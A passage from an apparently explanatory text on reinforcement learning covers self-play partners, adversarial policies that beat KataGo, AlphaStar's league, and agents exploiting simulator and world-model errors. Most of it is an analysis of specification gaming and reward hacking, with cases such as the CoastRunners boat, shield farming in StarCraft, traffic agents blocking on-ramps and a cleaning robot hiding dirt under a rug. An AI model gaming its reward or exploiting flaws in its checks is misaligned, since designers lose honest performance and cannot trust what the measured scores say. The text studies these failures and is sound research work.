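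Suppose two cooks share a ring-shaped kitchen. They deliver ten soups, worth 20 points each, if they walk round it in the same direction, but only two if they walk in opposite directions. An agent that always goes clockwise earns 200 points with a copy of itself. If half of all people go anticlockwise and won't change, it earns an average of 120 points with people. An agent that first watches which way its partner goes might deliver one soup fewer and earn 180 points with everybody. In self-play, the agent has no reason to learn to watch, because its copy always goes clockwise and watching would lose it 20 points. The transfer loss from always going clockwise is 180 − 120 = 60 points.

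Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play or with a population of other learning agents, and another with a model of human play built by imitating recordings of people playing together. The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but much worse with people. The agent trained with the human model did better with people overall, although the model was a crude imitation and often played badly.

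Later work found that human recordings aren't essential. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained a set of self-play agents from different random starting points and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these copies, including the unskilled early ones. The new agent scored higher with people than agents trained through self-play or with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner.

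The reason self-play partners fail is less clear. Results from the ring-shaped kitchen suggest that they settle on different conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main cause in the original Overcooked kitchens is simpler: two copies keep to a narrow set of situations, so neither learns what to do elsewhere. When training also included situations that an unfamiliar partner might cause, agents trained separately could cooperate. This would explain why practising with beginners helps. The paper concludes that the original game is a poor test of harder coordination problems and introduces a new version to test them.

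In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner but in a huge number of different kitchens. These agents then worked better with people than agents trained with competing methods did. A new kitchen puts even a familiar partner into unfamiliar situations, so this result fits Gessler and colleagues' explanation.

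### Go programs that lose to unusual play

In Go, self-play produced programs far stronger than any human. In theory, it could also have made them unbeatable, because a perfect strategy for a two-player game has no weakness to exploit. In practice, a program that plays itself learns to deal with the attacks it can make. If it misjudges some kind of position, its copy misjudges it too and doesn't steer the game there.

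In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program. KataGo did not learn during this training, so it could not correct any weakness the adversary found. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it was not good at Go in general. It led KataGo into positions where a large group of KataGo's stones formed a closed ring, and KataGo evaluated the group as safe until it was too late to save it.

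The same approach worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never trained against. People could learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, used it to beat a top program without computer help during the games.

The obvious defence is to train the program on these positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Some stopped the known attack, but none stopped a new adversary trained against the defended program. New adversaries won 91% of games against a KataGo trained on hand-made positions of this type, 81% against one trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a program with a different kind of neural network. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs had learned to handle particular examples but not the general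 rule, which a human player can learn from a short explanation.

### AlphaStar's league

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always trains against its latest version may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time. StarCraft II has similar cycles. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and investing in the economy can beat the solid defence.

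Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built AlphaStar's league to deal with this. The league contained three kinds of agent:

- Main agents were the ones meant to play people. They trained against themselves and against past members of the league, more often against those they found hard to beat.
- Main exploiters trained against the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
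- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league had in common.

An exploiter only had to find a trick that beat a main agent, even if it played poorly otherwise. The main agent then had to learn a defence. The exploiters periodically restarted from their initial policy, learned from human games, so that they would find new tricks. After 44 days of training, the main agents reached Grandmaster level with all three StarCraft races, above 99.8% of ranked human players.

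An earlier version of AlphaStar had the kind of weakness the exploiters were meant to find. In January 2019, it lost a live game to the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, after other versions had won ten in a row against him and another professional. Komincz kept flying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and away again, and AlphaStar kept turning its whole army round to meet them. Unlike the versions that had won, this one also had to control a camera, so the trick may not have been the only reason it lost.

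How well the league finds weaknesses depends on its exploiters. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) try to improve the search by giving exploiters specific goals. They also train agents to recognise what the opponent is doing and respond to it during the game.

A league isn't always necessary for beating people. The agent that reached first place in Generals.io in 2026 practised only against its current self. It could still have serious weaknesses, because KataGo was also far stronger than people before anyone trained an adversary against it. A ranking measures performance against whoever happens to play, and few players have spent months studying one opponent.

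### Why an adversary makes small errors expensive

Suppose an agent plays well except in one kind of position, where it always loses. If that position comes up by chance in one game in a thousand, the mistake lowers the agent's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but if an opponent can bring it about in nine games out of ten, the same policy loses at least 90% of its games.

The bounds for a fixed environment are usually too pessimistic because they depend on the largest error anywhere in the game. Against an adversary, however, the largest error it can reach is the one that matters, so making the practice game more accurate on average may achieve very little. In the example with four replies, the practice game with three of them was more accurate than the one with two, but the agent's strategy was worse because the missing reply was the one the opponent needed.

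People who play Overcooked with an agent create situations that never arose when it trained with a copy of itself, even though they aren't looking for its weaknesses. Training with a varied set of partners can cover many of those situations. Against an adversary, variety helps only if it happens to include the right attack, which is why AlphaStar's league and CFR-BR both train the agent against an opponent meant to exploit its weaknesses.

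How much a program loses depends on what its opponent can find out about it. Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone who didn't know Hyperborean's complete strategy could win the full 135 per game from it. The Go researchers could play as many practice games as they needed against a copy of KataGo. Keeping a program private makes such practice harder, but the adversary trained against KataGo also beat programs it had never played.

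## What if the agent exploits errors in the simulator?

Training an agent in a simulator can amount to searching for the simulator's errors, much as an adversary trained against a Go program searches for positions the program misjudges. Training tries a huge number of ways to play and keeps whatever scores best, some of which may score well only because the simulator is wrong. Some of the clearest measurements of this come from an experiment in which neural networks learned to imitate a level of the video game Doom and an agent practised inside the imitation.

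### Training inside a learned copy of Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) uses a level called Take Cover, in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room. The return is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The level counts as solved if an agent averages more than 750 time steps over 100 games.

The experiment had five steps:

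1. A program played 10,000 episodes with random moves and recorded the images and actions.
2. A neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, which has a memory of the game so far, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. A very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, practised entirely inside the second network's predictions. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the version that survived longest.
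5. The controller played the real game.

The model learned some of Doom's rules from the recordings alone. It stopped the player at the side walls, kept several fireballs moving at once and registered when one hit, but it could not keep track of how many monsters there were.

Because a monster may or may not shoot, the model predicts probabilities for the next moment of the game and then draws that moment at random from them. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the model almost always produces the most likely outcome. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games.

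| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |
| Best agent on the public leaderboard | – | 820 |

The controller trained at 0.10 got a nearly perfect score in the model but did slightly worse than random moves in the game, though the difference of 17 steps is small enough to be chance. Another controller survived 1,092 steps in the game, so the one trained at 0.10 fell at least 899 steps short of the best policy for the real game. A designer who saw only the scores in the model would have chosen the controller trained at 0.10.

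### How the agent stopped the fireballs

In early experiments, the controller learned to stop fireballs by the way it moved, which is impossible in Doom. In some episodes, its movements kept the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear.

The model had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random players rarely reach. The controller could learn movements that led to those situations and after which no fireball appeared. Because the model bases each prediction on its earlier ones, a fireball that disappears from one prediction can stay missing from later ones.

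The controller also had information that no player has. Its inputs included the second network's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to the internal state of a game engine. The controller could therefore learn which internal states led to fireballs and avoid those states.

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller could get the top score without a trick. The model represents "the monster shoots" and "the monster waits" as separate possibilities, and at this temperature it never switched to the first, so the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost every policy therefore got the top score, and training didn't favor policies that dodged. A game that rewards only winning creates a similar tie between quick and slow wins, but here the tie included policies that could not play at all.

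### Why a noisier model worked better

Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back and makes their paths harder to predict. Sometimes the player dies for no visible reason. The added randomness makes practice harder, but it hurts exploits more than dodging, because an exploit depends on the model making the same mistake every time.

Suppose an episode has 30 fireballs, and a trick removes each one 99% of the time in a quiet model and 80% of the time in a noisy one. The trick removes all 30 in 74% of episodes in the quiet model, but in only about one in 800 in the noisy one. A controller that keeps well clear of fireballs loses much less performance when their paths vary.

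Too much noise makes the model too hard for the controller to learn much. A controller trained at a noise setting of 1.30 survived 753 steps in the game, just enough to solve the level. It played more safely than the controller trained at 1.15, and its results varied much less from game to game.

Under the simulation lemma, any change in the probabilities counts as an error, even if the noise is useful. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing controllers in the real game, which is easy for Doom but not for an aircraft. They appear to have trained one controller per temperature, so 1.15 may not be exactly the best setting, but the gap between about 200 steps and about 1,000 is too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

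### Later agents trained in learned models

Ha and Schmidhuber avoided the problem in their other experiment, a car-racing game, by training the controller in the game itself and using the model only to interpret what the controller saw. Because the game itself awarded the points, the controller could not earn any by exploiting errors in the model, though those errors could still make it drive badly. It averaged 906 points, enough to solve the task, compared with 632 for a controller without the predicting network's memory.

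One proposal for harder games is to alternate between the real game and a learned model of it. The agent plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the agent practises in the improved model. If the agent has learned a trick that works only in the model, the trick fails in the real game, and the recording of that failure helps to correct the model.

*Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that practises throughout training in imagined sequences of about 15 steps. Each sequence starts from a situation recorded in the real game, so errors have little time to build up. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human recordings or a series of easier practice tasks. Getting a diamond requires a long chain of steps, from gathering wood to making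 an iron pickaxe.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds without practising in Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The agent then practised inside the model, with a penalty for straying too far from what the human players did. The penalty keeps the agent mostly in situations that the recordings cover, where the model is more reliable. The agent found a diamond in only 0.7% of test games, but Minecraft is far harder than Take Cover, where a controller with no such penalty learned to make fireballs vanish.

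A more accurate model does not always solve the problem, as Singh's two-room experiment showed. Another approach is to have the model estimate its own uncertainty. Ha and Schmidhuber think this helps but does not fully stop an agent from exploiting the model's errors.

### Hide-and-seek and StarCraft II

Hand-written simulators have exploitable errors too. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them.

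The first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. Baker and colleagues then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

After that, the agents learned many of the strategies that the designers had hoped for. Hiders blocked entrances with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over walls. But both teams also found faults in the physics:

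- Seekers surfed on boxes. An agent moved by applying a force to its own body, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent wasn't touching the ground. A seeker could climb onto a box from a ramp and ride it to the hiders' shelter.
- Hiders got rid of the ramps. If they pushed one into a corner of the playground at just the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

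Agents trained on StarCraft II battles learned to avoid fighting. Samvelyan and colleagues were building a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier. In the first experiments without reward shaping, rewards rose, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, recalls that the team discovered the problem only when they looked at the agents' behavior. The soldiers had run out of the area in which the agents controlled them, and StarCraft II's own computer player then took control of them and won the battles.

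The agents only had to learn to leave the area, instead of learning to aim, retreat and coordinate. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in player no longer intervened.

The designers wanted the agent to win and rewarded it for winning. The flaw was in the environment, so the rising rewards gave no sign that anything was wrong.

### AlphaDogfight: flying straight at the enemy

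In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of a contest in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighter jets in one-on-one gun fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's 16–4 in the final. It then won 5–0 against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew with a virtual-reality headset.

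Heron's program turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered off at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training contests normally forbid pilots to face off directly or to come within 500 feet of each other. The distance prevents accidents, and it also matters in combat because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

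Suppose a head-on attack wins 90% of simulated fights and a more careful approach wins 75%. Destroying the enemy scores +1, and losing one's own aircraft scores −1. In a simulator that doesn't model debris, the head-on attack averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the careful approach averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

Now suppose that in real combat, debris brings down the winner of a head-on attack 40% of the time. The average for the head-on attack falls by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, to 0.44. The careful approach is now better, and an agent that learned the head-on attack has a transfer loss of 0.06. If debris brought down fewer than one winner in three, the head-on attack would still be the better choice, however alarming it looked. (An air force that values its own pilots more than enemy aircraft would reach a different answer.)

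Heron's program also knew the exact state of both aircraft at every moment. That never happens in real combat, as Aviation Today (2020) points out. To win, the program had to keep its opponent inside a cone one degree across. At 3,000 feet, that cone is only about 52 feet wide, so a small error in the opponent's position could spoil the shot.

The organisers tried to make the match fair by showing Banger the same kind of information on a display. This makes the 5–0 result stronger evidence that the program was the better pilot in the simulator, but it doesn't show how either would do with real sensors. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* quotes Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator, as saying the AI had shown "superhuman aiming ability" but had worked only in a specific, limited scenario.

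### Bug or simplification?

Dan Javorsek, who ran the DARPA programme, told reporters that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He had seen some peculiar behaviour in the fights but did not identify a particular fault.

An artefact of that kind would be a bug, where the simulator does something its designers did not intend. Perfect information is a simplification, because the simulator was working as designed but left out something that matters in a real fight.

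| What the agent did | What made it possible | Bug or simplification? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed ramps through walls | Faulty contact physics | Bug |
| Left the StarCraft control area | The built-in player took over | Bug |
| Surfed on boxes | Agents could push themselves without touching the ground | Somewhere in between |
| Ran away forever | The playground had no edges | Simplification |
| Aimed with perfect information | The simulator gave exact positions | Simplification |

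The distinction doesn't change the transfer loss, but it affects how a designer can find the fault. A ramp going through a wall looks wrong to anyone who watches a recording. Running the agent in another team's simulator would also be a good test, because that simulator probably wouldn't have the same bug.

A simplification is harder to notice than an error because the agent's play can look skilful. A second simulator may not help, since its designers may have left out the same thing for the same reason. Asking someone who knows the real task gives the best chance of finding it. A fighter pilot can see at once that a pass at 100 feet breaks the training rules, and can explain why the rules exist.

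Removing a simplification can also have more drawbacks than fixing an error. Samvelyan and colleagues could fix the boundary without making their battles less useful for research, but replacing perfect information with realistic sensors makes a simulator slower and the task harder to learn.

The distinction is less useful for learned models such as the copy of Doom. Nobody wrote down how its fireballs should behave, so the model has no intended design and can only be compared with the real game.

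### From the simulator to the X-62A

After AlphaDogfight, DARPA moved the work to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that its dogfighting agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot sat on board. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the agents also had to stay inside real airspace boundaries while they fought. DARPA found "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but did not describe them.

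The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. In September 2023, the X-62A fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, 20 times the distance of the closest passes in AlphaDogfight. At the reported 1,200 miles an hour, presumably the speed at which the aircraft were approaching each other, they would have covered 2,000 feet in a little over a second.

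The software had safeguards, so the agents did not have to learn that such passes are dangerous. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes "safety trips" that limit how the aircraft may fly and help it avoid other aircraft and the ground. Johns Hopkins APL also built the training rules into the software that connects the agents to the X-62A. The agents broke none of these rules, and the safety pilots never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights.

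That is good evidence that agents and safeguards together can fly safely under test conditions. It doesn't show how well the agents fight, because Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to say how often the X-62A beat the F-16. The head of Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, told The War Zone that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements. The quoted remark doesn't show how well the agents fight either, because it doesn't specify the opponents or whether the fights were simulated.

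A later project, Have Remy, tested more directly whether skills learned in simulation carry over to real flight. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School trained dozens of agents to evade missiles. The agents learned in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, a method called domain randomisation. The best moved on to more realistic simulations, and at least five flew the X-62A against simulated missiles in autumn 2025.

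The agents mostly flew the manoeuvres that the pilots expected, but one agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, and the crew floated out of their seats. A simulator without passengers might have given the agent no reason to avoid this, although the account doesn't include details of its reward.

The participants agreed that the move from simulation to flight had worked. They weren't trying to measure how many missiles the agents avoided, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that engineers corrected code and loaded it into the aircraft within hours, but notes that the company's statement leaves unclear whether the agents trained further between flights. If they did, some of the success may have come from what the team learned from flying rather than from the original simulations.

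In April 2026, flights of the X-62A began to address the problem of perfect information. Agents had to intercept real aircraft using what an infrared sensor, carried in a pod, could detect. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, though an intercept is easier than a dogfight against an opponent who is trying to win.

Earlier work used a single special aircraft, but DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, which lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. The next programme will use converted F-16s to test several agents at once and to prepare for combat beyond visual range. James Valpiani, the programme's outgoing manager, said that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform in real war and how far people could trust it.

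## Is this specification gaming?

An agent that wins its practice game by waiting too long for the real game can seem to have found a loophole. Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal objective but not the designer's intention. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. Whether the agent that waits too long belongs in the same category depends on whether the specification is only the reward or also includes the practice game that the designer chose.

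("Reward hacking" often means the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some people use it only for exploits during training and others for any exploitation of an evaluation.)

### Boats, shields and dungeons

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

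Dharna and colleagues report that agents in small StarCraft II battles earned reward for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that recharge. The agents learned to leave Protoss units alive, let their shields recover and then deplete the shields again. If a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it earns 150 once, while stripping its shields ten times earns 500 and leaves the enemy in the battle.

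The dungeon game NetHack is a less clear case. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that ranked programs first by number of wins and then by median score. No program came close to winning, so median score decided the ranking. Score is a reasonable guide to good play, since human games that end in a win average about 7 million points. But a win requires only 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with as low a score as possible.

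The best program had a median score of 5,300. Some entries kept their characters on the first level of the dungeon, where weak characters are safer. Food is scarce there, which probably explains why so many starved. The organisers concluded that many teams had pursued score at the expense of descending further.

People did some of the gaming themselves, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as something that agents learned. The top three entries were hand-written programs with no neural network, and the best entry in the neural category combined a trained fighting routine with hand-written rules for everything else.

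Staying on the first level isn't always gaming, either. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning program stayed there until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly. Preparing for harder levels can be a way to win, just as gathering an army can. It matters whether the agent ever moves on, and the score measures this poorly. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) questioned whether rewarding the score would be enough to train an agent that wins. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on the score, but reports a separate measure of progress.

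### Is the practice game part of the specification?

The boat, the StarCraft agents and the NetHack programs all had objectives that rewarded the wrong thing. A massing agent may instead have a good objective. If it is rewarded for winning, and the designer wants it to win, the only fault may be that the enemy it trains against never grows.

On the narrow view, the specification is only the reward, so this agent is not gaming it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) divides safety problems along this line. Each of its small test environments has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer wants. The paper calls a problem one of specification if the reward differs from this function, and one of robustness if the two agree but the agent still does badly, such as when the environment changes after training. By this definition, a massing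 agent with the right reward has a robustness problem.

The best argument for the narrow view is that every practice game leaves something out. If the environment counts as part of the specification, any transfer loss can count as gaming, such as when the delivery agent took the short route because its practice map had no traffic. The term would then cover nearly every way a well-trained agent can disappoint its designer, and it wouldn't help identify what to repair.

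Krakovna and colleagues take the broad view, explicitly including the choice of training environment in the task specification. In one of their cases, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They trace such cases to a failure of abstraction, where the designer relied on a false assumption about the simulator, often without noticing. A designer who leaves out the enemy's growth because it seems unimportant makes the same kind of mistake.

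The best argument for the broad view is that a reward's effect depends on the environment. The points in CoastRunners would have done little harm if the targets had not reappeared. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon. The designers could have fixed the problem by changing either the points or the course, so it seems arbitrary to blame only the points.

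Dharna and colleagues sort their own cases into flawed objectives and flawed environments, but they call the distinction fuzzy. They class one case, in which StarCraft agents ran out of the control area and the game's built-in player took over, as a flawed environment because the team fixed the area's boundary. If the team had penalised the agents for leaving, they write, the same behaviour would have counted as exploiting the reward. The category therefore depends on how the team chose to fix the problem, which is awkward if it is meant to describe what the agent did.

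### Correct the reward and retrain

A better test is to keep the practice game unchanged, correct the reward and train a new agent. If the behaviour disappears, the old reward caused it, and the case is specification gaming even on the narrow view. If the behaviour remains, the cause is the environment or the training, and the case counts as specification gaming on the broad view at most.

The corrected reward has to be one the designer would also use in the real game. Otherwise the test would be worthless, because a designer can remove almost any behaviour by punishing it.

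A programmer named Whidden ran something close to this test by accident. Dharna and colleagues report that Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red with a reward for seeing new screens, which was meant to make it explore. The agent stopped in the first town to watch animated flowers and water, which kept producing slightly different screens. Whidden then raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new. The agent began to explore the rest of the map even though the flowers were still moving, so the reward had been at fault.

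In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) made the comparison more systematically by training agents in the same environments with a flawed reward and with the true one. The table shows the true reward each policy earned (higher is better). The ordinary policy is a sensible starting point, such as a model of how people drive.

| Environment | Ordinary policy | Trained on the flawed reward | Trained on the true reward |
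|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, the flawed reward was average speed, while the true reward depended on total commuting time. The agent used the few self-driving cars it controlled to block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway could move freely. In the tomato world, a robot earned extra reward by standing in a sprinkler, because every plant looked watered from there. Correcting the reward was enough to fix the scores in all four environments, so all four are specification gaming on either view.

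The result is harder to interpret when a designer changes several things at once. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, placed a robot on a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot can raise the count by covering dirt with a rug. Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts.

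| Policy | Sensor score | Pieces of dirt put in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the dirt | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Carry it to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The two policies' sensor scores are so close that an agent has almost no reason to prefer the honest one. Covering dirt takes one action and delivering it takes many, so an agent that explores at random will find the rug first. The agent that Osei trained on the sensor score covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

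Osei then added penalties for covering dirt and for ending an episode still holding it. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of four pieces. But it had also trained for longer and learned from recordings of genuine deliveries, and both agents used a single layout. The penalty explains why covering dirt was no longer worthwhile. It's less clear how many deliveries the agent would have learned to make without the recordings.

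### What the test shows about massing

In the earlier battle against a practice enemy that never grows, attacking at once leaves 6 survivors and waiting four turns leaves about 11.5. Whether waiting is specification gaming depends on what the designer wants and what the reward omits.

If the designer wants survivors and rewards survivors, the reward needs no correction. A retrained agent will again wait four turns, and it will lose its whole army against a real enemy that gains two units a turn. On the narrow view, this isn't specification gaming. The remedy is to let the practice enemy grow.

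Now suppose time also matters in the real game, and the designer would give up two survivors to win a turn sooner. A reward that counts only survivors leaves this out. With a corrected reward that subtracts 2 for each turn of waiting, attacking at once scores 6, waiting one turn scores 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 and waiting four turns scores 11.5 − 8 = 3.5. The retrained agent attacks at once, so the original agent was gaming its reward.

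If the designer cared only about survivors, deducting two points a turn would still stop the agent from waiting, but it would not be a correction. It would put a guess about how fast the enemy grows into the reward, which is supposed to express what the designer values. Suppose the real enemy gains one unit a turn. Waiting four turns would then leave 7.2 survivors, but the agent trained with the deduction would attack at once and have 6.

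The test can also be inconclusive. When quick and slow wins earn the same return, retrained agents may do either, so a single training run could wrongly suggest that the agent had a reason to wait. Several runs would reveal the tie. Training may also stop at a poor strategy even when the reward and the practice game are both right. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is a separate problem.

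The standard case, where the win condition is right and waiting is a disadvantage only in the real game, is specification gaming under the broad view but not the narrow one. The narrow view is more useful to whoever has to fix the agent, because calling the behaviour gaming suggests looking for a better reward, and no reward that accurately reflects the goal of the game would help here.

### When does a proxy reward stop working?

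The formal work on reward hacking mostly compares two rewards in one environment, which fits the narrow view. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as unhackable if no policy change that raises it can lower the true reward. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, only a multiple of the true reward meets this standard, so almost every reward in use fails it.

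Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser definition with two parts. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R only if the two are positively correlated over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This excludes rewards that never made sense in the first place. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, trained on the proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy did:

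$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

When people drive, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. But people hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so the correlation wasn't evidence of what would happen if cars did. Training favored blocking the ramps because it scored well. With the ramps blocked, higher average speeds no longer went with shorter commutes.

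Under this definition, a policy that beats the base policy isn't hacking, even if it falls far short of the best one. The definition also doesn't cover an agent with the right reward and the wrong practice game, but it could be extended by treating the return in the practice game as the proxy and the return in the real game as the true return. If the base policy is "attack at once", which returns 6 in the real game, the agent that waits four turns would be hacking if the real enemy gains two units a turn, because its return would be 0. It would not be hacking if the enemy gains one, because its return would be 7.2.

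A proxy reward often works for a while before it fails. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why with geometry. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a boat divides its effort between hitting targets, x, and making progress round the course, y, and the total can't exceed 3. The designer cares only about progress, but the reward is 2x + y. Training starts with x and y at zero and follows the steepest increase in reward. Both grow until the boat reaches the limit at x = 2 and y = 1. After that, it can raise the reward only by shifting effort from progress to targets, so it ends with x = 3 and y = 0. The true reward, y, rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

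If the reward were x + 2y instead, the boat would reach the limit with x = 1 and y = 2. It would then give up targets to make more progress and end with y = 3, the best possible result. Neither reward is correct, but the second is closer to what the designer wants. Karwowski and colleagues measure this difference as the angle between the training reward and the true reward, which is about 63 degrees for the first boat and 27 for the second. With more than two numbers, training still moves in one direction until it reaches a limit, then continues along that limit. Each time it changes direction, the true reward may start to fall.

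They tested this in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. This pattern can therefore occur without a bug or clever trick, but 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail, because designers don't choose rewards at random.

A designer who knows roughly how far the proxy can be from the true reward can calculate when to stop training so that the true reward never falls. This worked in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Both boats would have to stop when they first reached the limit. The first would keep its one unit of progress, and the second would miss its third unit.

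The same rise and fall can occur when the reward is correct. In the earlier poker experiments, strategies trained on a small practice game became less exploitable in full poker and then more exploitable again, although chips were the correct reward. A rise followed by a fall is therefore a reason to suspect the proxy, but it doesn't show whether the problem lies in the reward or the practice game.

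### Rewarding the army instead of the win

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for something that is only a means to winning can ruin an agent's policy. The paper's example has three states, which translate easily into a strategy game.

Suppose an agent fights one battle after another. It needs 100 turns on average to gather an army, and it loses 1 point for each turn it keeps the army. Attacking takes one turn, earns 100 points and uses up the army. If the agent attacks as soon as it can, it earns 99 points every 102 turns, or about 0.97 a turn.

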